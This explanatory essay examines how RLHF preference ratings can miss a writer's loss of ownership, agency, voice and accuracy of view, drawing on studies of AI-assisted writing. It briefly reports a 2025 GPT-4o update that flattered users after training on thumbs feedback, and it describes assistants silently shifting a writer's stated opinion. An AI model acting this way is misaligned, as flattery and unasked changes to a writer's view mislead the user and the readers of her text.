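# Recording Loss of Authorship and Agency in Human Preference Feedback

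## What do preference ratings measure, and what does it mean to lose authorship?

AI writing assistants are language models that draft, rewrite or correct text at a person's request. The companies that build them train them partly on human ratings, in which someone picks the better of two versions of a text or a user clicks a thumbs-up under an answer. These ratings measure which outputs people like when they read them. It is less clear whether they also measure what happens to a person who then sends the text out under her own name.

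Suppose a resident mildly favours a proposed bus lane and writes a paragraph about it for the local paper. Her draft says that the council should try the lane for six months and that she worries about the shops along the route. She asks an assistant to improve it. The new version is smoother and better organised, but it says that the council should introduce the lane now and that the gains to passengers outweigh any short-term disruption to traders. She likes it, clicks the thumbs-up and sends it in. A week later, a shopkeeper asks her why his losses don't matter. She rereads the printed paragraph and finds that she can't defend it, because she never held that view. The company still has her thumbs-up on record as an approval.

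The resident is fictional, but *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on much the same situation. British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, then received an AI version and edited it until it reflected their opinion. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers from the text alone. These readers thought the same writers held more extreme views when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. Because the experiment compares two texts from the same person, it shows that readers' impression of the writer changed, but not which text was closer to what the writer believed.

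### From ratings to an assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Engineers start with a language model that can only continue a piece of text, and train it on good example answers until it responds to requests. The model then generates two or more outputs for the same request, and a rater reads them and says which is better. This judgment is called a preference comparison. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, although Anthropic's early work with an eight-point scale still reduced each answer to A or B for training.

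The engineers next fit a reward model, which is usually a copy of the same language model with its output changed to a single number. The common way to fit it goes by the name of Bradley–Terry. Write r(x, A) for the score of output A in reply to request x. The reward model then predicts the rater's choice as follows:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a high score does not mean that an output is good in absolute terms. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often just the best of the alternatives on the screen, all of which may be wrong. If two rewrites of the resident's paragraph both overstate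 her case, the rater still chooses one of them.

In the last step, the assistant generates answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters, so nobody has to read these answers. Lambert describes the reward model as at best a proxy for what people want, which is why engineers limit how far the optimisation runs.

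Users give a thumbs rating to a single answer, without comparing it to another. Some companies use these ratings only to evaluate models, while others also train on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of training on them. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model added thumbs data as a reward signal, alongside other changes. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thought the user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

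By 2026, human ratings are one of several inputs to training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026 that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses that document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. In the basic form of this technique, a language model receives a request, a written principle and two outputs, and picks the output that better fits the principle. Developers also use rubrics, which are checklists a model uses to grade answers to a particular request. Price is a large part of the appeal of AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

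Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to improve its models. Lambert reports that the industry treats human data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. Switching to AI judges would not automatically solve the resident's problem either, because a rubric gives no credit for preserving the writer's view unless it includes that as a criterion.

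*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) classifies evaluations by three distinctions. An evaluation can look at the finished output or at the whole process of producing it. It can take the perspective of a third party or of the person who used the system. And it can concern quality, such as accuracy and fluency, or attitudes, such as enjoyment and ownership. Of the eight possible combinations, the standard benchmarks of the time covered only a third party's view of the quality of the output. Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 sessions in which people worked with four language models on tasks like summarising and writing metaphors, and found that the better model on standard tests was not always the better one to work with. Those models are long obsolete, but the distinctions still apply. A hired rater who compares two paragraphs is still a third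 party looking at an output. The resident who gave the thumbs-up was the user herself, but she too was rating the output, and she did so before anyone else had read it.

### Four things a writer can lose

"Authorship" covers psychological ownership, sense of agency, voice, and the accuracy of the expressed view. These usually occur together, but a writer who uses an assistant's output can lose some and keep others. Loss of authorship here means losing any of the four by using an output.

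Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is "mine", regardless of who holds the legal rights. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. It differs from declared authorship, meaning whom a person publicly names as the author, because people regularly sign texts that don't feel like theirs. For example, a mayor might dictate the argument of a speech to her speechwriter and strike out the lines she dislikes. Even if the speech states her view exactly and sounds like her to old friends, she may still feel that it is somebody else's.

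Sense of agency is the feeling of having controlled how a text was written. For example, a consultant might let an AI assistant answer a routine invitation by piecing together refusals she has written before. The email sounds like her and gives the answer she would have given. She would happily call it hers, even though she had no part in writing it.

Writers' sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) define control as the degree of influence that users have over AI-generated text, following Draxler and colleagues. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant designed to make some ungrammatical suggestions. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group found the assistant easier to use but submitted letters with more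 grammatical errors. Based on what participants did and said, Rismani and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency may depend more on what an interface lets people do than on what they know about the system. A study of 48 people needs follow-up, but it gives a reason not to treat a writer's confidence as proof that she was in control.

Voice is the set of habits in wording and tone that make a text sound like a particular person. A scientist who writes in her second language revises a draft with an assistant sentence by sentence, accepting some changes and refusing others. The claims are her own, she steered every revision and she feels that the article is hers, but her sister says that anyone could have written it. Writers can notice a loss of voice and still be satisfied with the result. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on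 a language model rated their essays as less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with them.

The expressed view is the position that readers take a text to state. It is accurate when it matches what the writer thinks. Changing one word can make it inaccurate. For example, someone might write a letter herself, ask only for a grammar check, and get back a copy in which "may" has become "will". The letter still sounds like her, she feels that she wrote it, and she controlled nearly all of it, but it now makes a prediction she doesn't believe.

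These losses also differ in who can detect them. Only the writer can report on ownership and sense of agency. Anyone with her older texts can at least roughly check whether a new one keeps her voice. Checking whether it expresses her view requires both the writer, who knows what she meant, and readers, who know what they understood.

### Authenticity, agency and disempowerment

Philosophers discuss related losses in terms of autonomy, which is broadly a person's capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense her own. Prunkl (2024), in *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, argues that debates about AI conflate two concerns. Autonomy as authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and aims are her own rather than the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Autonomy as agency concerns whether she can make choices and carry them out, which requires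 real options and the freedom to use them.

An assistant can push the two in opposite directions. Someone with weak English who wants to contest a benefits decision can now send a competent letter, and her agency has plainly grown. If the assistant swaps her actual grievance for a stronger-sounding one, and she comes round to it because it reads so well, it is no longer obvious that the aim of the letter is hers. (Agency in this sense is a capacity, and differs from the sense of agency, which is a feeling. The consultant with the automatic refusal lost the feeling and kept the capacity.)

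Authenticity is harder to define, since outside influences shape everyone's values. On one influential account, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a motive is a person's own if she reflects on it and identifies with it. Prunkl discusses a complication called adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what is available. The standard example is Jon Elster's fox, which can't reach the grapes and decides that it didn't want them. Prunkl applies the idea to online recommendations, and it also applies fairly directly to writing assistants. A writer who only ever sees polished, confident drafts may come to want polish and confidence, and her ratings will then be sincere. Philosophers disagree about whether, or when, a preference formed this way fails to be her own, and her ratings can't settle the question.

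Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) needed a definition of disempowerment that they could apply to transcripts in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. An interaction with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. By values they mean deeper guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. Actions include those that others take on her behalf.

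In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override the environment. Or she might see the facts correctly and care about the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment for her. If that comment fails to reflect her position, the action is misaligned with her values even though her perception and judgement are intact.

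The public comment is the same kind of case as the bus-lane letter, and it shows how the definition relates to the four losses. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, so the misstatement in the forest comment counts even though the person could have written an accurate one. The mayor is not disempowered by her ghostwritten speech, because it expresses what she believes. The scientist whose article sounds like anyone's is not disempowered either, unless she deeply values sounding like herself. A loss of authorship can therefore be real to the writer and still fall outside the definition. In some conversations, though, the loss clearly met the definition. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back with regrets, in phrases like "it wasn't me".

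People delegate writing because they want to, and in many cases they are right to. A tenant who needs a formal notice to her landlord doesn't need it to sound like her, and if the dates are correct, she has lost nothing she cares about. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that neither deference nor the loss of a skill is necessarily disempowering. People who navigate by GPS, for example, are no worse off for having forgotten how to steer by the stars. The researchers found that users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with disempowering potential, and they leave open the possibility that this partly reflects "a robust human desire to defer".

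A loss of ownership is therefore a drawback to weigh against the time saved and the clearer prose, and it need not be a harm. How much it matters depends on the text, since most people would care more about keeping a wedding speech their own than a complaint about a parking fine. A writer is entitled to knowingly give up some of her voice for a clearer paragraph. The resident with the bus lane did not make that choice, because she did not know she was giving up her opinion.

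## Why can a choice between two texts leave the writer's loss out?

The resident's thumbs-up couldn't record a loss that she hadn't noticed. A preference comparison can also miss a loss that the writer knows about perfectly well, and the reasons are partly arithmetic. In compact form, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the function, given earlier, that turns a gap between scores into a probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what engineers get when they fit this formula to raters who don't behave as it assumes. They prove that the best fit is the set of scores whose predicted choices come closest to the choices in the data. In other words, a reward model learns to reproduce choices. More comparisons make it more accurate about what raters choose, but if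 raters ignore something when they choose, a million more comparisons won't put it back.

### A cost that the rater only partly counts

Suppose that a text has a quality q, meaning how good it looks to a reader, and an authorship cost a, meaning how much authorship its writer loses by using it. Its value to her is then

U = q − a

A rater may count only a share w of the cost, so that the score behind her choices is r = q − w·a. At w = 0 she ignores the cost, and at w = 1 she counts all of it. For the bus-lane paragraph, the options might look like this (the numbers are invented):

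| Text | Quality q | Authorship cost a | Value to the writer U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished draft | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Light edit | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Her own text | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The light edit serves the resident best. The polished draft serves her worst, and she would do better to send her own text untouched.

A rater chooses between the polished draft and the light edit. If she ignores the writer's loss, the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, and the gap of 0.8 means she picks the polished draft 69% of the time. If she counts the loss fully, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, and she still picks it 40% of the time because the formula treats every choice as noisy. If w is the weight she gives the loss, the two texts tie when 2.0 − 1.5w = 1.2 − 0.3w, or w = 2/3. Even a rater who counts half the loss therefore picks the polished draft 55% of the time.

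Reward models learn from many raters at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the formula's assumptions, which include that a single number captures what people prefer and that it makes no difference who is rating. Suppose half the raters ignore the writer's loss and half count it in full. Together they pick the polished draft about 55% of the time, so a reward model with one score per text has to rank it first. About 66% of the raters would need to count the full loss for the polished draft and the light edit to be picked equally often.

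The model is crude in at least two ways. Subtraction implies that enough polish can make up for any loss, but some writers would refuse to sign a misstatement however well it read. The loss, a, can also be negative. If a rewrite finally expresses what someone with weak English has been trying to say about her benefits claim, it conveys her view more accurately, and a rater who ignores a will undervalue the rewrite.

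### Four ways for the cost to drop out

A paid rater who compares two versions of a stranger's letter will never have to defend the letter to a shopkeeper. She doesn't bear the writer's loss, so her w is close to zero unless she makes an effort to imagine it. Whether that matters depends on whose judgement she is supposed to supply. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might.

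None of these roles automatically includes the resident whose name goes on the letter, but Coyne's evidence role gives a reason to include her. If raters provide evidence about a fact, designers should choose people who are in a position to know it, and the resident is best placed to know whether a paragraph states her view. She should therefore do the rating. If she can't, developers can show outside raters her original draft. They could then catch a "may" that has become a "will", although they still couldn't tell whether the result feels like hers.

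Developers who recruit writers as raters also need to clean the data carefully. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of filtering out or downweighting items on which raters disagree. If nine outsiders like the polished draft and the writer doesn't, such a filter may discard the only rating that records her loss.

Changing the rater isn't enough if both options cost the writer the same. Suppose the assistant offers the resident two full drafts, with qualities of 2.0 and 1.6 and an authorship cost of 1.5 each. The gap between their scores is

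(2.0 − 1.5w) − (1.6 − 1.5w) = 0.4

and w has disappeared. She picks the better draft 60% of the time whether she cares about authorship deeply or not at all. The drafts are worth 0.5 and 0.1 to her, so she would rather have kept her own text, but she has no way to express that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general result: adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given request leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

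A public service run by the French government shows how easily a choice between two texts can leave out the writer's loss. Visitors type a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 such votes by February 2026, which are used to rank the models with a Bradley–Terry model. Many of the requests raise no question of authorship, since nearly a third concern science, technology or education. But a visitor who asks for a cover letter gets two complete letters. The letter would go out in her name, so her vote could in principle reflect what she would lose by using each one, but the choices don't include a version she wrote herself.

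Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) state in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a preference dataset can only measure preferences about features that differ between the two responses. If both answers in every pair express secular values, the votes can't show whether raters prefer secular values to traditional ones. They also found that what differs depends largely on how developers generate the answers. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the request. In another, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these varied more in content.

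When both texts cause the writer the same loss, the remedy is therefore to include an option that causes little loss, such as a light edit or the writer's own draft. When the resident compares the polished draft with her own text, the gap is 1.2 − 1.5w, so her choice depends on w again. She picks the polished draft 77% of the time if she ignores the loss and 43% if she counts it. In practice, two AI drafts rarely cause exactly the same loss. If one keeps the six-month trial and the other drops it, an ordinary comparison captures that part of the loss but misses any loss the drafts share.

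A writer may also rate a text before she discovers her loss. The resident discovered hers a week after rating the paragraph, when the shopkeeper questioned her. When a writer first reads a draft, she can count only the loss she foresees. If she expects a loss of 0.2 and it turns out to be 1.5, she rates the draft like someone with a w of about 0.13, however much she cares about authorship. The remedy is a second rating after she has used the text, though whether delayed ratings differ is a separate, empirical question. A second rating helps only if something has revealed the loss by then. If nobody had challenged the resident, she might have given the same thumbs-up a week later.

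Finally, asking which text is "better" can leave out the writer's loss. A writer can truthfully answer that the polished draft is better and still not want to send it because it doesn't feel like her own. Raters also interpret such words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

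The remedy here is to ask about the writer's loss separately. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into distinct dimensions and deciding how to collect ratings for each, including who gives them. For a writing assistant, outside readers could judge clarity while writers judge whether they would stand behind the text. But this remedy is also open to Ghafouri and colleagues' objection that people often answer survey questions on which they have no settled opinion by making up a preference from whatever comes to mind. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging harm rather than authorship, but a question such as "how much is this text yours?" may be just as unfamiliar, and developers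 would need to check that people answer it the same way twice.

Each remedy solves one problem and leaves the others. A developer can get the right rater by asking the writer herself which of two full drafts is better, right after she reads them. But if both drafts take away the same amount of authorship or agency, her choice won't show the loss. She also hasn't used the text yet, and she may judge the drafts on quality rather than on what she lost.

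### What raters reward

In the model, q stands for whatever makes readers like a text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated some of what goes into q by reanalysing PRISM, a public dataset. Participants first said how much various attributes of AI answers mattered to them. They then held several conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. It compares answers that the same person scored for the same message, so the results don't depend on how generously each person rates or how easy each request is to answer well.

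Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, with other measured features held constant. The equivalent difference was 3.69 points for relevance to the request, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. The survey had not asked participants about length, formatting or refusals.

These are associations, and longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted. The association is also modest compared with the spread of the ratings, since the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. All the measured features, together with which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations. In later turns, when both answers came from the same model, the association with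 length fell to 1.84 points.

Whether people rewarded the attributes they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those attributes. They first used simple features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content. On these measures, people who gave an attribute high priority rewarded it no more than others did (an average difference of 0.00 points). The difference was 0.33 with combinations of features chosen to predict what readers perceive, and 0.85 when the measure was how other participants perceived the model that had written the answer. Stated priorities therefore carry some information, but they seem to refer to broad impressions and give little information about the concrete properties of a text.

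People's concrete requests were more informative about how they weighed length than their rankings of abstract attributes. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and the rankings added nothing detectable to that prediction. This gives some support for asking writers a specific question about authorship instead of assuming that their choice of the "better" text will reflect it.

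PRISM included no such question. None of the seven attributes in the reanalysis (values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness) concerns the rater's own authorship. The closest is whether an answer reflects the rater's values or cultural perspective, but people can share the values in an answer without wanting to sign it. Most of the conversations were also about values or controversial topics or were left open, and nobody had to use the text. The data show that thousands of ratings can be collected without measuring authorship, and that raters favor length, among other things, but they can't show that people disregard authorship when they rate. In a writing task, a longer rewrite will often contain more of the model's words and fewer of the writer's, so q and a may well rise together, although PRISM doesn't test this.

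Taste also varies between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues controlled for length and examined which other features were associated with winning a comparison. On LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Informal language and slang raised it by 7 points among Reddit users, whereas a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 in PRISM. Unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, but definite opinions lost 8 in PRISM. A reward model would therefore favor or penalize a writer's slang and hedges according to whose votes trained it, regardless of how she normally writes.

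### HALIE and the case for asking the person who uses the text

In 2022, Lee and colleagues built their three distinctions into HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), a framework for evaluating process, first-person experience and ownership as well as output quality. They exclude cases where a person only reads and judges outputs and cannot influence the text. They call this human evaluation rather than interaction, and an ordinary preference comparison falls into that category.

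Their results are dated, since they come from models of the GPT-3 era, but they still show how the perspectives can differ. In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected a model's summaries of news articles. Outside evaluators judged 89% of the summaries by a small model, TextBabbage, to be consistent with the article, against 65% for the larger TextDavinci. The crowd workers, however, rated TextDavinci more helpful, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.4, and made smaller changes to its drafts. TextBabbage tended to copy long stretches of the article, which keeps a summary accurate but apparently makes it a poor starting point.

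In the metaphor task, 32 people wrote metaphorical sentences with a model's suggestions. The writers were most satisfied when they worked with TextDavinci, but outside evaluators gave the sentences written with it the lowest marks. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are at most a hint. In open-ended conversation, users rated TextDavinci above an older model, Davinci, on most qualities, but were equally willing to keep talking to either. Lee and colleagues suspect that Davinci's more specific replies made up for its faults.

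The gap also appeared in tasks with right and wrong answers. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model when it answered alone, but people who consulted it did as well as those who used the best assistant. On one of the five crossword puzzles, people with TextDavinci solved less of the grid correctly but were more likely to call it helpful. Lee and colleagues suggest that confident, fluent misinformation misled them. They rated the assistant after working with it for up to half an hour, so even a rating given after use can fail to reflect worse performance.

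Measuring effort by counting edits can also hide a loss of authorship. Researchers, including Lee and colleagues, often treat a small number of edits as a sign that the model's text was useful. But a writer may leave a sentence alone because it says exactly what she means or because she has stopped trying to direct the text, and the edit count is the same in both cases.

Lee and colleagues stress that the surprising results on the question-answering task were a minority. They also thought that later models, tuned for conversation, might have narrowed the gap between standard tests and real use. That may be true of helpfulness and ease, which such tuning targets. It is harder to assume for ownership, because HALIE did not establish how the older models performed on it. Writers rated the statement "I feel like the metaphorical sentences are mine" on a five-point scale after each metaphor session,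 but Lee and colleagues do not list ownership among the measures they analysed for that task.

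## How much ownership do people feel over text written with AI?

Several experiments since HALIE have focused on psychological ownership. On a seven-point scale, people rated their ownership of a short story at a little over 6 when they wrote it alone, about 4.6 when a model wrote it from a prompt as long as the story, and less than 2 when a model wrote it from three words. People can feel less ownership of a text but be more satisfied with it.

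### What the questionnaires measure

The concept of psychological ownership comes from organisational psychology, where Pierce, Kostova and Dirks developed it in the early 2000s. People can feel it about many things besides texts, as a nurse might about "my ward". They tend to feel it more strongly about things they have put time, energy and something of themselves into, and writing usually takes all three.

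Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked people to rate their personal ownership of a text, responsibility for it, personal connection to it and emotional connection to it, then averaged the four ratings. The wording of the questions was close to that of earlier research on student writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, used the same four questions and worded the first as "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?"

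People gave similar answers to all four questions. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was .96 in Joshi and Vogel's first experiment. This justifies averaging the answers, but an average can hide an important difference. The mayor with the ghostwritten speech might give 7 for responsibility and 2 or 3 for everything else, averaging about 3.5. Someone who gives 3 or 4 to every question could get the same average, but only the mayor would accept responsibility for the text if a journalist asked about it. Answers like the mayor's were probably rare in these experiments because the participants were writing stories about things like a boy, a boat and a cat, and nobody was going to hold them responsible for what they wrote.

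Other researchers ask about contribution. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) had people rate statements such as "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision." The consultant with the automatic refusal would have to disagree, even though she happily calls the email hers. A fall in "ownership" may therefore mean different things in different experiments.

Polimetla, Gero and Glassman, in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, object to exactly this looseness. They compared how ten earlier papers had treated ownership and found that some meant control, some meant originality, and some left participants to decide. Their alternative has nine subdimensions in three groups:

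| Group | Subdimension | What the creator rates |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Embodiment | How far the work embodies her values, personality and identity |
| Person | Occupancy | How often it preoccupies her |
| Person | Recognition | How much recognition she gets for it |
| Process | Control | How much control she had over creative decisions |
| Process | Intentionality | How deliberate those decisions were |
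| Process | Effort | How much physical or mental effort she put in |
| System | Production | How closely she worked on it physically |
| System | Abstraction | How closely she worked on the concept |
| System | Interdependence | How independently she worked |

Interviews with 21 creative professionals, including a novelist, an architect and a ceramicist, tested the framework. Each participant described one project that felt strongly like their own and one that didn't, then rated both on nine subdimensions. All nine ratings were higher for the strongly owned projects. Ratings of the other projects varied much more, which suggests that people lose ownership in different ways. Before they saw the framework, participants talked mostly about control, the concept, and putting themselves into the work. A filmmaker who had ghostwritten for someone else's film felt no ownership, because other people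 decided what happened to the scenes and dialogue.

The interviews are a fairly weak test. Participants chose projects they felt differently about, so liking one more could have raised all its ratings, and none of the projects was described as AI-assisted. But nine separate ratings can distinguish cases that a single average would merge. The consultant would score low on control and effort and possibly high on embodiment. Joshi and Vogel's questions don't cover control, whereas Polimetla and colleagues treat it as part of ownership, a choice they acknowledge is debatable.

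Embodiment also combines two of the losses described earlier, because it covers both values and personality. The scientist whose article sounds like anyone's might rate embodiment low, and so might a writer whose letter sounds like her but misstates her opinion. Neither questionnaire would have helped the resident in the bus lane example on the day she sent in her paragraph, because she hadn't yet noticed the change.

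### The AI Ghostwriter Effect

People may put their own name on a text that they don't feel is theirs. Draxler and colleagues studied this with postcards in a 2024 paper. As Joshi and Vogel describe the experiment, people either wrote a postcard themselves or edited or chose one that an AI had written, and then signed it. They did not feel that the AI-written cards were theirs, but they did not list the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues named this the AI Ghostwriter Effect. According to Lou and colleagues, people felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but they still named themselves as authors. In a follow-up, participants were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI.

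People have ordinary reasons for signing something that doesn't feel like theirs. They sign a postcard to show the recipient who is thinking of them, and they don't credit whoever wrote the verse in a printed birthday card. The name on a business letter shows who is responsible for its contents. Some writers may also worry that readers will think less of them if they mention the AI. The follow-up is consistent with these explanations, since people's willingness to share credit depended on who had helped them.

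Declared authorship is therefore a poor measure of whether people feel a loss of ownership. In the postcard experiment, feelings of ownership changed a good deal while declared authorship hardly changed, so a researcher who recorded only the names would have concluded that nothing was lost. Declarations can also suggest a loss that the writer didn't feel. A student whose university requires her to declare every use of AI may name a grammar checker on an essay that feels entirely her own. For the same reason, a company that logs whether users send a draft under their own names learns very little about whether the draft felt like theirs.

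### Longer prompts and the plateau

How much ownership people feel depends on how much they put in. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, 31 people produced four short stories each, all of 150 to 200 words and all about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves. For the other three they wrote a prompt of a set length, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned it into a story. The averages were as follows, with mental demand and ownership rated from 1 to 7 and similarity measured by a program that gives identical texts a 1:

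| What the person wrote | Minutes | Mental demand | Similarity of prompt to story | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 9.5 | 4.1 | 1 | 6.29 |

The rankings of the conditions were very consistent across people. Kendall's W was .84, on a scale from 0, where the rankings have nothing in common, to 1, where they are identical.

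A second experiment, with 34 new people, found that still longer prompts did not close the gap. Ownership was 4.69 when prompts had to be at least 150 words, 4.70 with a minimum of 175 and 4.54 with a minimum of 200, compared with 6.19 for stories people wrote alone (W = .43). The benefit of longer prompts levelled off once the prompt was 75–100% of the story's maximum length.

In these experiments, the longest prompts come closest to the resident's situation. Few people gave only instructions. Most described the plot, and some prompts read like partly finished stories, so the model was in effect rewriting what the person had written. Ownership was still about 1.6 points lower than for unassisted writing.

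Effort doesn't explain that gap, because writing a prompt of 150 words or more took about as long as writing the story, and the differences in time, mental demand and effort were not statistically significant. The clearest remaining difference is that the model had changed the text. Joshi and Vogel suggest that ownership may have levelled off because the similarity between prompts and stories did. People typed more in the second experiment, but the stories came no closer to what they had typed. If so, writers should feel more ownership when an assistant keeps more of their text. Joshi and Vogel also ran the same prompts through two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the stories were no more similar to the prompts.

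### Does making people work harder help?

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tiresome to submit instead of setting a minimum length, because people don't want an assistant that refuses short requests. In one version of the interface, people had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The holding or sliding decreased as they typed more words, and prompts of 150 words or more required none.

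With an ordinary button, the 29 participants wrote prompts with a median length of 15 words and gave a median ownership rating of 28 out of 100 for the story. The medians rose to 35 words and 41 points when participants held the button, and to 49 words and 47.5 points with the slider. The effect on ownership was much less consistent than in the earlier experiments. The paper gives W as .13, although the test statistic printed next to it implies .17. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice or growing interest in the task may explain part of the increase.

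With the ordinary button, people could write a prompt of any length, and they typically wrote far fewer than the 50 words at which ownership had reached 3.9 out of 7. Everyday chatbot requests may well be closer to three words than to 50, at least for stories that people have no particular reason to care about.

One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it" after moving a slider, even though this added nothing to the story. In a second experiment, with 30 other people, the interface also showed AI-generated questions about the story, such as how two characters had become friends. Prompts in the slider and button conditions grew by about 100 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the experiment without the questions. With about 30 people in each experiment, a modest gain could have gone undetected. Across the data, mental demand predicted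 ownership better than the prompt's length or its similarity to the story.

Hard work seems to make a text feel more like the writer's own even when the work is pointless, so a low ownership score may partly reflect an easy task. This makes it harder to treat the score as a measure of loss. The tenant who gets her formal notice in ten seconds will probably report little ownership, though she has lost nothing she wanted. The equal-effort comparison in the first experiment is stronger evidence of a real loss, because people worked about as hard with the model as without it and still felt that the story was less theirs.

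### Lower ownership and higher satisfaction

Many assistants offer one sentence at a time instead of writing a whole text at once. Zhang and colleagues built such an editor and tested it with 176 people. Each participant wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with generic suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a version of the same model presented as a coach for style and tone. In the two assisted tasks, people had to request each suggestion, which appeared in grey until they accepted or ignored it.

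This design leaves the writer in charge of nearly everything, and writers wrote about 70% of the final words themselves. They still felt less ownership, by 1.03 points out of 7 for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. They found the assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding on a seven-point scale and made roughly half as many edits. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails, by 0.28 points, and found no reliable difference for the cover letters.

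Zhang and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with what they had written. They say little about the answers, but an appendix gives the averages for six groups of participants, who differed in task order and in whether the suggestions were personalised. Averaged across those groups, the ratings out of 7 were:

| Task | Ownership | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 5.6 | 4.8 |
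| Proposal, generic suggestions | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Cover letter, coaching | 4.8 | 5.6 |

In all six groups, people reported less ownership and more satisfaction when they wrote with AI. A developer who saw only the satisfaction ratings would conclude that the suggestions had helped, and would miss the loss of ownership that the same people reported in the same short survey. A thumbs-up is presumably closer to a rating of satisfaction than of ownership.

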